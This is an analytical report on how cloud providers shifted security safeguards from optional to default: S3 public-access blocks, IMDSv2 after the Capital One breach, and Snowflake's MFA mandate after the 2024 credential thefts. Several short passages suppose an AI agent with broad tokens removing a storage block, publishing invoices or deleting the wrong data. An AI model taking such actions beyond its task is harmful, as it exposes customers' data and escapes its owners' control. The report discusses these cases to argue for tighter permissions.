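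On 15 November 2018 AWS released S3 Block Public Access, a free control that overrides other permissions. AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* describes four settings. Two block new public grants, one for access lists and one for policies. The other two apply to existing grants. One makes S3 ignore public access lists, and the other limits a bucket with a public policy to its owner and AWS's own services. A customer can apply the settings to one bucket or a whole account, and changing a single bucket can't undo an account-wide block. AWS uses automated reasoning to decide whether a policy counts as public, so the customer no longer has to.

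From the control's release, all four settings were on by default for buckets that customers created by hand in the console. Customers had to turn the settings on themselves for buckets they created through the API, the command line or templates, the automated methods that large cloud users tend to rely on.

AWS closed this gap in April 2023. AWS's *Heads-Up*, published the previous December, told customers that every new bucket, however they created it, would have the block on and access lists disabled. The rollout, which left existing buckets unchanged, began on 5 April, and AWS (2023) reported on 28 April that it had reached all regions. If somebody now tries to attach a public policy to a new bucket, S3 returns an "access denied" error.

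Suppose that at each stage the shop's web designer tries to attach a policy that makes a bucket public:

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before November 2017 | The policy takes effect, and the shop has to inspect its permissions to notice |
| From November 2017 | The policy takes effect, and the console labels the bucket "Public" |
| From November 2018 | S3 refuses the policy if the shop created the bucket in the console after that date or has turned on the block; otherwise the policy takes effect |
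| From April 2023 | S3 refuses the policy on any new bucket until somebody removes the block; older buckets behave as before |

The customer still decides who has access, but has to remove the block on public access in a separate step before AWS will accept a public grant. AWS does not need to know what is in the bucket to enforce the block.

AWS made the control a default for every new bucket more than four years after releasing it. The risk of breaking customers' systems probably explains some of the delay. AWS warned customers who needed public buckets that they would have to revise their scripts and templates, and gave them about four months to do so.

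### Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft released an equivalent control for Azure in 2020, and storage accounts created after November 2023 block public access by default. An Azure storage account can hold many containers, Azure's counterpart to buckets, so one setting covers them all.

Google Cloud customers can apply a control called public access prevention to a single bucket, a project, a folder of projects or the whole organisation (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025, *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*). A company that sets it for the whole organisation does not depend on each team to protect its own buckets, but somebody at the company still has to set it.

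### Coverage and exposure since 2022

The most regular measurements come from Datadog's yearly studies of cloud security. Datadog sells cloud security products, including one that finds public buckets, so it has a commercial interest in showing that risks remain. Its sample consists of its own customers, who are probably more careful than average. In its 2023 study, Datadog called the sample "likely skewed toward the positive".

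The table combines the 2023 and 2024 editions of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* with Tafani-Dereeper's summary of the 2025 study. A bucket is "covered" if a block is on for the bucket or for the account that holds it.

| Data from | S3 buckets covered | S3 buckets public | Azure containers covered | Azure containers public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 52% | – | – | – |
| Autumn 2023 | 72% | 1.5% | 21% | 5% |
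| September 2024 | 79% | 1.48% | 42% | 2.6% |
| 2025 study | Levelling off | – | Levelling off | – |

In 2024, 21% of S3 buckets had no full block on public access, but only 1.48% of all buckets were public by Datadog's definition. About one in 14 buckets without a full block was therefore public. The rest were still private because nobody had opened them to the public, but a single mistake could have exposed them.

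Datadog's definition of "public" is also narrow. It counts an S3 bucket only if a policy lets anyone read every object in it. It excludes buckets set up as static websites, which is reasonable because customers meant those to be public. It also misses buckets and files opened through access lists, the subject of AWS's 2017 emails. The share of buckets with something strangers can read is therefore higher than 1.5%, by an unknown amount.

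Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), published in November, no longer reports coverage or exposure. It reports that 47% of organisations use S3 bucket policies to restrict access to trusted accounts or networks, up from 33% a year earlier. These figures cannot be added to the series in the table because they count organisations rather than buckets, and a company with one such policy and a hundred unprotected buckets would still be counted.

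The 2026 edition also reports that Azure creates long-lived keys for its AI services by default, which works against security, and that 97% of Azure organisations leave this default unchanged. Customers evidently keep most defaults, whether or not they are safe, so the provider's choice has a great deal of influence.

### Separating the default from other causes

Datadog attributes the rise in S3 coverage to both wider awareness and AWS's new default, and calls secure defaults "extremely powerful". The figures are consistent with that view, but they don't measure how much of the rise came from the default.

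S3 coverage rose by 20 percentage points in the year to autumn 2023, although the default applied for only about half of that year. It rose by just 7 points the following year, when the default applied throughout. Some slowing was likely because fewer uncovered buckets remained, but the uncovered share also shrank more slowly in relative terms, by about 42% in the first year and 25% in the second. Something besides the default must have contributed to the first rise. The default did not cover old buckets, but customers could cover all of theirs at once by turning on the block for a whole account.

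The share of public S3 buckets barely changed between Datadog's 2023 and 2024 measurements, but both were taken after the new default took effect, so they cannot show whether the share dropped at the time. A steady share is still a little surprising. If customers with 1,000 buckets, 15 of them public, add 200 more and leave the default block on, the public share falls from 1.5% to 1.25%. To keep it at 1.5%, they would have to make three more buckets public. They may have done so deliberately, for websites and downloads. Alternatively, a change in the sample may explain the result. The 2023 sample consisted of customers of Datadog's cloud security product, while the 2024 sample also included customers who used Datadog for monitoring or logs, and who may have been less careful about security.

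Azure is a better comparison because Microsoft changed its default between the two measurements. The share of Azure containers that were public fell by almost half, while the share of public S3 buckets stayed flat, even though customers of both had heard the same warnings about open storage. This is the best evidence in the series that changing the default reduces exposure.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The new default did not close any old containers, so for the public share to fall from 5% to 2.6% through new private containers alone, Azure customers would have had to almost double their containers in less than a year. More likely, some customers also closed or deleted old public containers, or the change in the sample accounts for part of the fall. The coverage figure for 2023 is doubtful too, since Datadog gives it both as 21% and as "two out of five". If the second is right,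 coverage hardly rose.

A cleaner test would compare S3 buckets that customers created by script shortly before and shortly after April 2023. Awareness would be nearly the same in both groups, so a large difference in coverage or exposure would suggest that the default caused it. Datadog has published data by age on the security of Amazon's metadata service, but not on the security of buckets.

Since April 2023, new S3 buckets have blocked public access by default, so a single mistaken policy produces an error message instead of exposing the data. No one knows how many breaches this has prevented, because a refused request leaves no exposed bucket for researchers to find.

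### Old buckets, overrides and public files

Tafani-Dereeper notes that data continued to leak from public storage in 2025, including medical records, database backups and financial records. Such leaks can still happen in three ways under the default.

The new default applied only to new buckets. A bucket created by script in 2016 still has its 2016 permissions unless someone has changed them. The problem shrinks only as customers delete old buckets, and companies often keep backups and logs for years. AWS could have imposed the block on public access on existing buckets too, but that would have broken every website that relied on a public bucket, and AWS had no reliable way to tell those buckets from ones made public by mistake.

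Some customers need public files, as the shop does for its photographs. The shop can keep the bucket private and serve the photographs through a content delivery network, a service that distributes copies of files to visitors. Datadog recommends this because it is usually cheaper and faster. Alternatively, the shop can remove the block from the bucket and publish the files directly. If the invoices are in the same bucket, they lose the block's protection too, and a policy that opens "all objects" will expose them. The default is therefore most useful to customers who keep public and private files in separate buckets, and that decision is again up to the customer.

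Most public storage seems harmless. Tenable, another security vendor, scanned cloud storage between October 2024 and March 2025 and found sensitive data in 9% of what was publicly accessible, according to ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively*. Almost all of that data was confidential or restricted. If Tenable's 9% also held for the 1.48% of S3 buckets that Datadog found public, about one bucket in 750 would be public and contain sensitive data. This is only a rough estimate because the two companies studied different samples.

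The few harmful cases can be serious. *AWS S3 Bucket Security* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a 2025 intrusion in which attackers found access keys in a public bucket and gained administrator rights within eight minutes. McDaniel wrote the post for a company that sells scanning for leaked credentials.

The last route is a deliberate override. To make a new bucket public, a person or program must first delete the block with a single API command, which requires a specific permission. This separate step makes an accident unlikely, but a setup script can include it, and then every bucket the script creates lacks the block. Companies can prevent this with a rule set above the individual account, so that even the account's administrator cannot remove the block.

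The same permission matters when the shop has an AI agent manage its bucket. If the agent's token only allows it to read and write files, the agent cannot remove the block, even if it misjudges its task. With an administrator's token, it can remove the block and publish the invoices in two commands.

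## The Capital One breach and Amazon's metadata service

In July 2019 the American bank Capital One revealed that an intruder had copied personal data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank kept the data on AWS. Capital One's own mistakes let the intruder in, but the intruder also exploited an AWS service that gave out credentials without checking who had prompted the request. Four months later AWS released a stricter version of the service. For years it left most customers to make the switch themselves, and surveys have tracked how many did.

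### How the intruder obtained credentials

A program on a virtual machine often needs to use other AWS services. For example, the shop's website has to read product photographs from a bucket. The shop could write an access key into the website's code, but such keys leak, as McCarthy's catalogue shows. AWS offers the instance metadata service instead, which gives a virtual machine information about itself and temporary credentials that AWS replaces frequently. The customer attaches a role, which is a set of permissions, to the machine, and any program running there can ask the service for that role's credentials. The service's address works only from inside the machine, so a stranger on the internet can't contact it directly.

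However, an outsider can sometimes get a program on the machine to make the request, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Suppose the shop's website lets suppliers submit the web address of a photograph, which it fetches and displays. If someone submits the metadata service's address instead and the website doesn't check it, the website may fetch and display the machine's credentials. The metadata service answered such requests as it did legitimate ones, because both came from the machine itself.

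At Capital One, the program that relayed the request was a web application firewall, which screens traffic to a website. CyberScoop's *Amazon Web Services finds no ‘significant issues’ at other companies* quotes Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer, who wrote that the intruder got in through a misconfiguration of the firewall and then, AWS believed, used SSRF. He also wrote that the permissions Capital One had set were "likely broader than intended". The credentials on the firewall's machine gave access to credit card applications, which a firewall has little reason to read.

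The FBI arrested a former AWS engineer over the breach. Capital One said the government believed it had recovered the data and had no evidence of fraud. In August 2020 the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined it $80 million, or about 75 cents per person affected. The OCC (2020) faulted the bank for failing to assess the risks properly before moving major systems to the cloud, and for fixing the problems too slowly. It credited the bank for notifying customers and for its remedial work. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2020) notes that the findings also covered the design of the bank's network security controls in the cloud.

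### Dividing the breach between the two shares

The breach depended on four things, which AWS's shared responsibility model would assign as follows:

| What happened | Whose duty | Did that side fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The firewall relayed an outsider's request | Capital One, which installed and configured it | Yes |
| The metadata service answered with credentials | AWS, which designs and runs the service | Disputed; the service worked as designed |
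| The credentials could read far more than the firewall needed | Capital One, which set the role's permissions | Yes |
| The storage service handed over the files | AWS | No; the credentials were valid |

Under the shared responsibility model, this breach is correctly counted as the customer's responsibility. Capital One made two errors, and correcting either would have prevented the theft or made it much smaller.

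The second row is harder to classify. AWS is responsible for the security of the services it runs, but nobody broke into the metadata service. The complaint is that the service's design turned a customer's modest mistake into a very expensive one, and AWS's model doesn't make clear whether AWS has a duty to prevent that. At the time, customers who knew about the danger could get some protection by writing rules on the machine itself to restrict which programs could contact the service.

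### The senators' case and Amazon's reply

Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in August 2019 to ask about AWS's part in the breach, and received Schmidt's account in reply. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a statement from Wyden's office, they asked whether Amazon's failure to protect its servers against SSRF was an unfair business practice under federal law, and argued that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft.

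The senators based their case on what Amazon knew and what its competitors had done. According to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services*, they wrote that Google had included mandatory protection against SSRF since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017. A researcher prominently demonstrated the weakness in AWS in 2014. In August 2018, about a year before Capital One disclosed the breach, another researcher told AWS about the weakness and recommended precautions like those of Google and Microsoft, CIO Dive reported.

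Amazon called the letter "baseless" and blamed the misconfigured firewall. Its spokesperson said SSRF was one of many later steps, and that the intruder could have used other methods "given the level of access already gained". Schmidt had argued in August that SSRF was not the main factor, that AWS gave customers clear guidance on it, and that AWS sold its own firewall that could block such attacks.

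Amazon was right that the breach began with Capital One's errors, but the senators' claim was that Amazon shared the responsibility, and a breach that needs several failures can have several parties at fault. Amazon's argument that the intruder could have used other methods is better, because a protection that the intruder could easily have bypassed would have made little difference. Whether that argument holds depends on how much control the intruder had. If the intruder could only make the firewall relay requests, blocking those requests to the metadata service would probably have kept the credentials safe. An intruder who could run programs on the machine would have had other ways to get them. Amazon did not name an alternative method in the statements that CRN quotes, so outsiders had little basis for judging the claim.

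The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers* reports that the FTC confirmed receiving the senators' letter but would not comment on a possible investigation. The $80 million penalty the next year was against Capital One.

By mid-August 2019, AWS had begun scanning public internet addresses for signs of misconfigured servers, and Schmidt promised that it would "err on the side of over-communicating" with customers. As with the 2017 bucket emails, AWS could detect a possible misconfiguration but had to ask the customer to confirm it.

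### How version 2 blocks relayed requests

AWS released version 2 of the metadata service (IMDSv2) in November 2019. The original (IMDSv1) answers any single request from the machine. Under version 2, a program must first ask for a session token, then present it with every request for information or credentials. The token lasts up to six hours and can be used directly only from the machine where the session began.

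An extra step would not help much if an attacker could have both steps relayed. In AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, the company explains how it tried to prevent this:

- The program has to ask for the token with a PUT request, a type that websites and browsers rarely use. AWS studied firewalls from other vendors and found that the vast majority would not relay one, even when misconfigured.
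- Proxies, which pass requests between networks, normally add a header, or line of information, recording the original sender. The service refuses to give a token to any request that carries this header.
- An attacker who exploits a flaw in a website usually controls only the address it fetches. To get past version 2, the attacker would also have to change the type of request, read the token in the reply, and add it to a second request.
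- The reply containing the token can't leave the machine by default. Each network packet carries a counter that falls by one whenever a device forwards it, and the packet is dropped at zero. AWS starts the counter at one, so if the customer has accidentally set up the machine to forward traffic, the token never reaches the attacker.

These measures complicate the senators' comparison with Google and Microsoft, whose metadata services required a fixed header on each request. An attacker who controls only a request's address cannot add that header. But AWS points out that many web application firewalls forward every header they receive, so they would also forward the fixed header if an attacker included it. The protections the senators cited might therefore not have stopped an attack through a misconfigured firewall like Capital One's. IMDSv2 probably would have, unless the firewall also relayed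 PUT requests. PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services* connects IMDSv2 to the same kind of misconfiguration.

The senators had a stronger point about feasibility. AWS introduced a protection within four months of the breach becoming public, which suggests it could have done so after the warnings of 2014 or 2018.

IMDSv2 does not protect against software already running on the machine, because that software can request a session token itself. Datadog reports in its 2026 study that the malware family Shai-Hulud, which spreads through tampered software packages, collects credentials from the metadata service. An AI agent running on the shop's virtual machine could also obtain the role's credentials under either version of the metadata service. The role's permissions, which the shop sets, would determine what the agent could do with those credentials.

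### Why AWS left version 1 on

When AWS released version 2, it enabled both versions on every machine by default. It recommended allowing only version 2, but kept version 1 for customers who had "tools and scripts" that used it and were comfortable with their existing security. AWS still describes version 1 as "fully secure" and presents version 2 as extra protection against mistakes elsewhere.

Version 1 stayed on, so customers gained little from version 2 until they disabled version 1. An attacker can use version 1 on any machine that still accepts it, even if all of the customer's own software has moved to version 2. AWS acknowledged in *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) that customers get the full benefit only when they disable version 1. The figures below therefore count machines that enforce version 2, which means they refuse version 1 requests.

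The argument for keeping version 1 was compatibility. AWS warns customers that programs relying on version 1 might not work correctly once they enforce version 2. An old backup script might request credentials, receive an error and stop, and the shop might not notice until it needed the backup. A provider that caused such failures on millions of machines to prevent a less common attack would anger customers, some of whom would have lost data.

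Customers can check for this problem before they switch. From the first day, AWS supplied a count of version 1 requests on each machine. It advised customers to enforce version 2 once a machine could start up and do its normal work with the count at zero. Customers could also tighten access gradually, for instance by making a storage bucket reject credentials obtained through version 1.

For a large company this is a lot of work. Datadog's *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024) divides it into finding the machines that still use version 1, working out which team owns the software, changing and redeploying that software, and turning on enforcement. The count applies to a whole machine, which may run dozens of programs, and the person who wrote the program still using version 1 may have left the company. Some of the software also comes from other companies. In Datadog's 2023 study, Houston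 Hopkins, the security engineer quoted earlier, called for continued pressure on vendors whose commercial products did not support version 2. A customer using such a product could not fulfil its duty until the vendor updated it. AWS helped from February 2020 by checking that new products in its software marketplace supported version 2.

Datadog's data roughly indicate how many machines had a real compatibility problem. In October 2023, 73% of virtual machines had used only version 2 over a two-week period, but just 21% enforced it. About half of all machines apparently could have enforced version 2 but did not. Datadog concluded that the vast majority could do so "without any functional impact or disruption". A year later, 70% had used only version 2 and 32% enforced it.

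That conclusion is somewhat too confident, because a two-week window can miss a script that runs at the end of each quarter. Datadog also identified the version from logs of how programs got their credentials for other AWS services, so it would have missed a program that used version 1 only to look up, say, the machine's name. Even so, compatibility cannot explain most of the missing enforcement. It was a serious obstacle for the 27% to 30% of machines where programs had recently used version 1, and a possible but unproven one for the rest.

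### Adoption and AWS's changes of default

Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) found that 7% of virtual machines enforced version 2 of the metadata service in September 2022, almost three years after its release. The sample covered more than 600 organisations, and 95% of those using virtual machines had at least one machine that did not enforce version 2. Datadog attributed the low rate of enforcement to the lack of a secure default. AWS had already begun to plan changes, and the share of machines enforcing version 2 rose in each later study.

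| Data from | Machines enforcing version 2 | What AWS had changed since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 7% | Released version 2 as an option (November 2019) |
| October 2023 | 21% | Let makers of machine images require version 2 (late 2022); required it in its own Amazon Linux 2023 (March 2023) |
| September 2024 | 32% | Required it for quick launches in the console (November 2023); added an account setting (March 2024); planned it as the default on new hardware types (mid-2024) |
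| 2025 study | About half | The 2024 changes had been in place for longer |

The 2025 figure, from Tafani-Dereeper, is the newest because Datadog's 2026 edition does not report the share. A machine image is the template, including the operating system, from which a customer starts a virtual machine. Other makers of operating systems followed Amazon Linux. The Linux company SUSE announced in *Image Changes in AWS EC2 for IMDS Access* that it was switching its new images to version 2 in coordination with AWS.

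The timing suggests that the defaults mattered. After one of the most publicised cloud breaches on record, AWS offered the safeguard with documentation and free tools for nearly three years, yet 93% of machines still did not enforce it. The share that did enforce it tripled in the following 13 months, when AWS began building the requirement into images. Hopkins considered AWS's more secure defaults the change with the biggest impact. Datadog also credits wider awareness, and there is no comparison group to separate the two effects.

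The ages of the machines provide better evidence. In the 2023 study, 31% of machines launched in the past several weeks enforced version 2, compared with 13% of those more than a year old. In Datadog's 2024 study, the figures were 42% and 10%. The machines over a year old in September 2024 were the survivors of those running in 2023, when 21% of all machines enforced version 2. If many customers had tightened their old machines, the share among the survivors should have risen above 21%, but it was only 10%. The 2024 study covered a broader set of Datadog's customers, which may explain some of the drop, but most of the growth evidently came from customers replacing old machines with new ones.

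A safer default can spread faster among virtual machines than among storage buckets. Companies keep buckets for years, but many of them rebuild virtual machines every few weeks, and each new machine can start with the safer setting. In 2024 the average organisation enforced version 2 of the metadata service on 47% of its machines, but the figure for all machines was 32%. Organisations with many machines must therefore have enforced it on a smaller share of them, which fits Datadog's account of how hard the change is for large companies.

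The new defaults also had gaps because AWS tied them to particular ways of launching a machine. A customer who used a script to start an older hardware type from an older image got none of the new defaults. In September 2024, 58% of machines less than two weeks old still did not enforce version 2 of the metadata service. For storage, by contrast, AWS eventually changed the default for every new bucket, however the customer created it.

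AWS (2024) announced the account setting that makes version 2 the default for all new machines, but the customer has to turn it on. AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* describes a stricter setting, under which a machine that does not require version 2 will fail to launch. Neither setting changes machines already running with version 1, and the customer has to apply them in each AWS region or use a policy that covers several at once. Together, these steps protect a company well, but only if it already knows about the problem.

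Enforcement rose by roughly 18 percentage points in the year after Hopkins predicted, in 2024, that it would soon level off. But Tafani-Dereeper found that older machines lagged and that new ones often still accepted both versions. Datadog reports that Google Cloud and Azure enforce comparable protections by default, so their customers did not face the same choice.

### Offering a safeguard and enforcing it

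The customers who most need an optional safeguard against their own mistakes are often unaware of those mistakes. Capital One evidently did not know that its firewall would relay requests to internal addresses. If IMDSv2 had been available as an option in early 2019, the bank would have had no special reason to look for a setting that guards against relayed requests. If IMDSv2 had been the default, it would have protected the bank even if no one there had anticipated the problem.

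AWS could have required version 2 gradually instead of leaving it optional. Switching off version 1 for everyone in 2019 would have broken a great deal of working software and given customers little time to prepare. But AWS could, for example, have required version 2 on all new hardware types from 2020, because customers who move to new hardware usually test their software anyway. It did not plan that step until mid-2024. AWS also had a count of version 1 requests for each machine, so it could have set a deadline and contacted customers whose machines still used version 1.

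The compatibility argument is strongest for existing systems and weakens as customers replace old software and vendors update their products. It justifies a transition period, but not an indefinite one. The length of that period should depend on how much harm the old behaviour allows and how many customers would lose a working system. AWS could measure the number of affected customers better than any customer could. Providers faced a similar decision over whether to require multi-factor authentication or only offer it.

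The same problem can arise in a service that an AI agent calls. If the shop's storage provider added a safer delete command with a waiting period but kept the old one, the agent could still use the old command. The shop could rely on the waiting period only after the provider removed the old command or blocked the agent's token from using it.

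## Stolen passwords at Snowflake and mandatory multi-factor authentication

In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to copy data from well over a hundred customers of Snowflake, a cloud service for storing and analysing companies' data. The accounts they entered did not use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which Snowflake offered but did not require, much as AWS did with IMDSv2. Snowflake has since moved to make MFA mandatory for people. Programs can't answer a second login prompt, so Snowflake needed a different remedy for them, and the same difficulty arises with AI agents.

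### Where the passwords came from

Mandiant, which investigated the thefts with Snowflake, found that most of the passwords came from infostealers, malware that collects saved logins and browser data from an infected computer (*M-Trends 2025 Report*, 2025). Criminals sell and share the stolen data in searchable collections, so a thief can look up logins for a particular service. The infected computers belonged to customers' employees and contractors, and some were personal machines. In several cases a contractor had also used the computer for gaming and for downloading pirated software. Contractors often work for more than one company, so a single infected laptop can give a thief access to several companies.

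The oldest stolen password came from an infection in November 2020 and still worked when the campaign began in April 2024. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports Mandiant's finding that about 80% of the accounts used had earlier credential exposure. The compromised customers had not turned on MFA, changed the exposed passwords, or set up network allow lists, which restrict logins to approved addresses. Any one of these three protections would have stopped many of the logins. Mandiant found nothing particularly new or sophisticated in the attackers' methods.

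The usual victim count, 165, has had two meanings. It began as the number of organisations that Mandiant and Snowflake notified as potentially exposed, as The Hacker News' *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (2026) points out. Prosecutors now use it for customers whose data the criminals reached. The Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* (August 2026) gives "at least 165" in one place and "over 150" in another. It also dates the intrusions from February to October 2024, while Mandiant's count dates from June, so Mandiant's count and the prosecutors' may not cover the same organisations.

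The harm went beyond Snowflake's customers. The records stolen from AT&T covered the calls and texts of nearly all its mobile customers during six months of 2022. Prosecutors said the thefts affected at least 100 million people and cost the victim companies over $9.5 million, not counting those people's own losses. The conspirators collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms.

### Snowflake's position and the missing control

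Snowflake maintained from the start that nobody had breached its platform. In a joint statement on 2 June 2024, Snowflake and the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike said they had found no evidence that a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of the platform had caused the thefts. Snowflake repeated this in July, after the two firms finished investigating. Mandiant traced every case it handled to stolen customer credentials, and prosecutors later relied on the same account.

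The attackers had also entered a former Snowflake employee's demo accounts, which held no sensitive data and were not connected to the company's own systems. Snowflake said the attackers could get in because the demo accounts, unlike its corporate systems, did not have MFA.

Snowflake's critics mostly accepted that attackers got in with customers' passwords, but objected to how little control customers had over MFA. In June 2024 CIO Dive reported that Snowflake did not turn on MFA by default and did not let administrators enforce it for a specific role. Ofer Maor of the security firm Mitiga told CIO Dive that Snowflake left the decision to each user, whereas most business software vendors let administrators require MFA.

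Other accounts from customers and advisers agree. Tenable's *Ensure multi-factor authentication (MFA) is turned on for all human users* tells users to enrol individually through their own profile pages. In TechTarget's *Experts weigh in on Snowflake database MFA features*, the analyst Todd Thiemann recalls that users received no prompt to enrol and had to find a setting buried deep in the interface. SELECT's *Snowflake MFA Setup* explains that an administrator could run a query to list everyone without MFA. The administrator could then follow up with them. In iTWire's *Snowflake admins can now make MFA mandatory, thank goodness* (2024), a chief information officer describes asking and reminding people "over and over again".

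Customers had other controls. They could change old passwords and set up network allow lists, as Snowflake urged in its June statement. They could also have staff log in through single sign-on, in which the customer's own login system checks the user and can ask for a second factor. But a user who also kept a Snowflake password could still log in with that alone. So customers could have protected themselves much better than they did, but they had no simple way to require MFA for every password.

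Microsoft's 2016 white paper assigns the decision whether to use MFA to the customer. At Snowflake, individual users, including contractors, made that decision, so a company could be responsible for a login that it could not directly secure with MFA.

Security specialists disagreed about how far Snowflake should go. Kaustubh Medhe of the security firm Cyble warned in CIO Dive that putting too much accountability on vendors might weaken everyone else's sense of responsibility. Chester Wisniewski of Sophos, another security firm, said that people who have the choice "will continue to choose the wrong thing". Medhe's concern seems less serious for MFA than for a duty that depends on knowing the customer's business, because Snowflake can ask for a second factor without knowing what is in a database.

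### From an option to a requirement

In July 2024 Snowflake gave administrators the policy they had lacked. The company then moved towards requiring MFA itself, in the following steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Administrators can require MFA of all users. Anyone without it sees a prompt, which returns three days after being dismissed |
| October 2024 | New customer accounts require MFA of human users by default |
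| December 2024 | Snowflake announces that it will block all password-only logins by November 2025 |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | All people who use passwords need MFA for the web interface, but can still use other tools without it |
| May to July 2026 | New human users need MFA everywhere, and customers can no longer create program accounts that use passwords |
| August to October 2026 | The same rules apply to all existing users |

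The last three rows follow the timetable in Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, which replaced the plan of December 2024. The final deadline moved from November 2025 to August 2026 and then to October 2026. Snowflake attributed the last change to customer feedback that the earlier milestones were too complex. Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026) introduced a tool that lists the users who still sign in with only a password and lets a customer extend its deadlines.

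Even with these delays, Snowflake went further than AWS did with storage buckets or the metadata service, by setting a deadline for existing customers too. One reason may be that MFA usually interrupts people only briefly. An employee who sees the new prompt can enrol and carry on working, while a program that loses access stops until somebody fixes it. The requirement still does not cover trial accounts or the reader accounts that customers use to share data with outsiders.

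The attacks began in April 2024, and the last phase of the MFA requirement was due to finish 30 months later. It is unclear how many customers adopted MFA in that time. In December 2024 Snowflake declined to tell the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive how many used it or how many still logged in with only a password. There is no equivalent for Snowflake of Datadog's yearly surveys of AWS, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the optional policy from that of the requirement.

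### Accounts used by programs

Many Snowflake user accounts belong to programs. A program that loads the shop's sales into a database each night has its own user name, and nobody is present to approve its login. Snowflake's *Multi-factor authentication (MFA)* therefore limits MFA to people who log in with passwords and tells customers to use another method for programs.

Snowflake separates human users from programs with a label that the customer's administrator sets. A user labelled PERSON, or without a label, counts as human and needs MFA. A user labelled SERVICE is a program and can't use a password. A third label, LEGACY_SERVICE, temporarily let a program keep its password while its owner updated the software.

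Treating unlabelled users as human is the safer default, but some programs stopped working when Snowflake began requiring MFA. The software vendor BlueConic's support page *Multi-factor authentication causing issues with my Snowflake Connection* suggests switching the affected account to LEGACY_SERVICE to bypass the requirement. This restored the connection but again left the account exposed to stolen passwords. Snowflake had planned to block these legacy users from the web interface in April 2025, but under the revised timetable they could still sign in there with only a password. An administrator who put the label on a colleague's account, by mistake or to avoid complaints, would have removed that person's MFA requirement too.

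The exception was due to end in the final phase. Keboola, a data company, told its customers in *Snowflake Blocks All Password Authentication* that their rollout would start on 7 September 2026 and that connections still using a password would fail. Accounts used by programs were thus among the last to lose password-only access, because somebody had to change the software first.

Snowflake offers programs several replacements for a password:

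- With a key pair, the program holds a private key and uses it to sign its login request. Snowflake checks the signature with a matching public key, so the secret never travels over the network.
- With workload identity federation, the cloud platform where the program runs vouches for it, and the program needs no stored password or key.
- A programmatic access token takes the place of a password in tools that can't yet handle MFA. Snowflake (2025) ties these tokens to roles and makes them expire by default.

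Some of these methods protect better than others. An infostealer could copy a private key or an access token from a contractor's laptop, just as infostealers copied passwords. Expiry limits how long a stolen token works, and its role limits what the thief can do with it. Workload identity federation removes the stored secret but works only for programs on a platform Snowflake can recognise.

### Requirements at AWS, Azure and Google Cloud

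The three large cloud providers also began requiring MFA in 2024. AWS started in May with root users, the logins that control an entire AWS account. The rule first covered the accounts that companies use to manage their other accounts, and was extended to the remaining root users by mid-2025. Microsoft started in October 2024 with everyone who signs in to Azure's web portal, and a year later began to include the command-line tools that create, change or delete resources. Google Cloud announced in November 2024 that it would phase in MFA over the following year, first for people with passwords and then for those who sign in through their employer's login system.

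AWS's rule covered the fewest people. It required MFA for the most powerful login but let customers decide whether to require it for ordinary employees, whose passwords may give access to a lot of data. Microsoft's rule applies to any user account, even one used by a script, so customers have to move their scripts to identities designed for programs, which are exempt from MFA, as they are at Snowflake.

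Little public evidence exists on how many breaches these rules have prevented. According to Google Cloud, the share of attacks on its customers that began with weak or absent credentials fell sharply during 2025, while Google was phasing in its requirement. A successful mandate might produce such a drop, but the number of these attacks may have risen even as their share fell.

Infostealers also collect browser cookies, and a cookie from a completed login can let a thief in without a password or an MFA prompt. Mandiant therefore recommends making cookies expire and using forms of MFA that resist interception. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* also describes attackers using tokens stolen from other companies' software to take data quietly and on a large scale. As stolen passwords become harder to use, thieves are likely to seek tokens more, and AI agents usually act with tokens.

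### Tokens and people's logins for agents

MFA works because a thief who copies a password from a laptop does not normally have the owner's phone. An agent has no phone, but the shop could store the secret that generates one-time codes on the same machine as the agent's password, so that the agent could answer the prompt itself. A thief who broke into that machine would then probably copy both the secret and the password.

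A person can complete MFA when the agent first gets access. Suppose the shop's owner wants an agent to prepare sales reports. The owner signs in to the database service with a password and a second factor, sees which permissions the agent is requesting, and approves them. The service then gives the agent a token, and the agent never receives the owner's password. OAuth, a common standard for granting access to programs, typically works this way. MFA protects the approval, but afterwards anyone who has the token can use it.

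For that reason, the token should expire quickly. The oldest password in the Snowflake campaign still worked more than three years after it was stolen, whereas a token that expired after an hour would have been worthless before a criminal could sell it. But an agent that works for weeks needs a way to renew its token. If it uses a second, longer-lived secret, the shop has to protect that secret as carefully as a password.

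All of these measures are aimed mainly at thieves. An agent that deletes the wrong data is using its own token, which the service has every reason to accept. The measures therefore differ in how well they deal with the two risks:

| Measure | A thief copies the agent's token | The agent deletes the wrong data |
|---|---|---|
| The token expires after an hour | The thief has at most an hour | No protection; a deletion takes seconds |
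| The service accepts the token only from approved addresses | Blocks use from elsewhere | No protection |
| The token permits only reading | The thief can read but not delete | Prevents the deletion |
| A person must sign in again with MFA before any deletion | Blocks deletion, but not copying | Gives the person a chance to stop it |

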